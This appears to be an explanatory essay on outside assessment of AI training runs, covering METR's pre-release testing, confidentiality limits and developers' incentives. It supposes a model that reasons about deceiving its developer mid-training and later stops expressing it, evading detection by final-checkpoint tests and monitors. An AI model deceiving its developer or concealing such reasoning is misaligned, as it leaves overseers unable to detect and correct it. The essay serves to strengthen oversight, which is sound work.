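Most outside assessments examine a model near the end of its training. For example, before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the independent evaluator METR (2026) used API access and some information from Anthropic to test how well a version of the model could do AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

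A test of the last checkpoint can miss a warning sign that appeared earlier. If a model reasoned openly halfway through training about deceiving its developer, and later updates suppressed that reasoning, the final model might show no sign of a problem. An assessor with access to earlier checkpoints could see the change, and if they also had the training data, they could check whether the developer had removed the cause of the reasoning or only trained the model to stop expressing it.

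Developers know their systems far better than outsiders do. They have strong reasons to find faults that hurt performance, but less reason to look for harm that doesn't affect the product. Under pressure to release a model, they may also accept the first explanation that lets them continue. Outsiders can help most with these cases, although methods for assessing a whole training run are still immature.

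Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence and considered the amount of reinforcement learning the most important missing fact, but that figure is commercially sensitive. OpenAI answered the reviewers' other main questions by adding information to its post. Even so, Redwood Research says the post wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

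A developer can limit what it reveals to an assessor. It can run the assessor's tests on its own computers and return only the results, or let the assessor examine a short stretch of an old run. It can also share a log of each alarm and the changes that followed, without the underlying data. The assessor could then see how many corrections the developer tried before the monitor stopped raising alarms.
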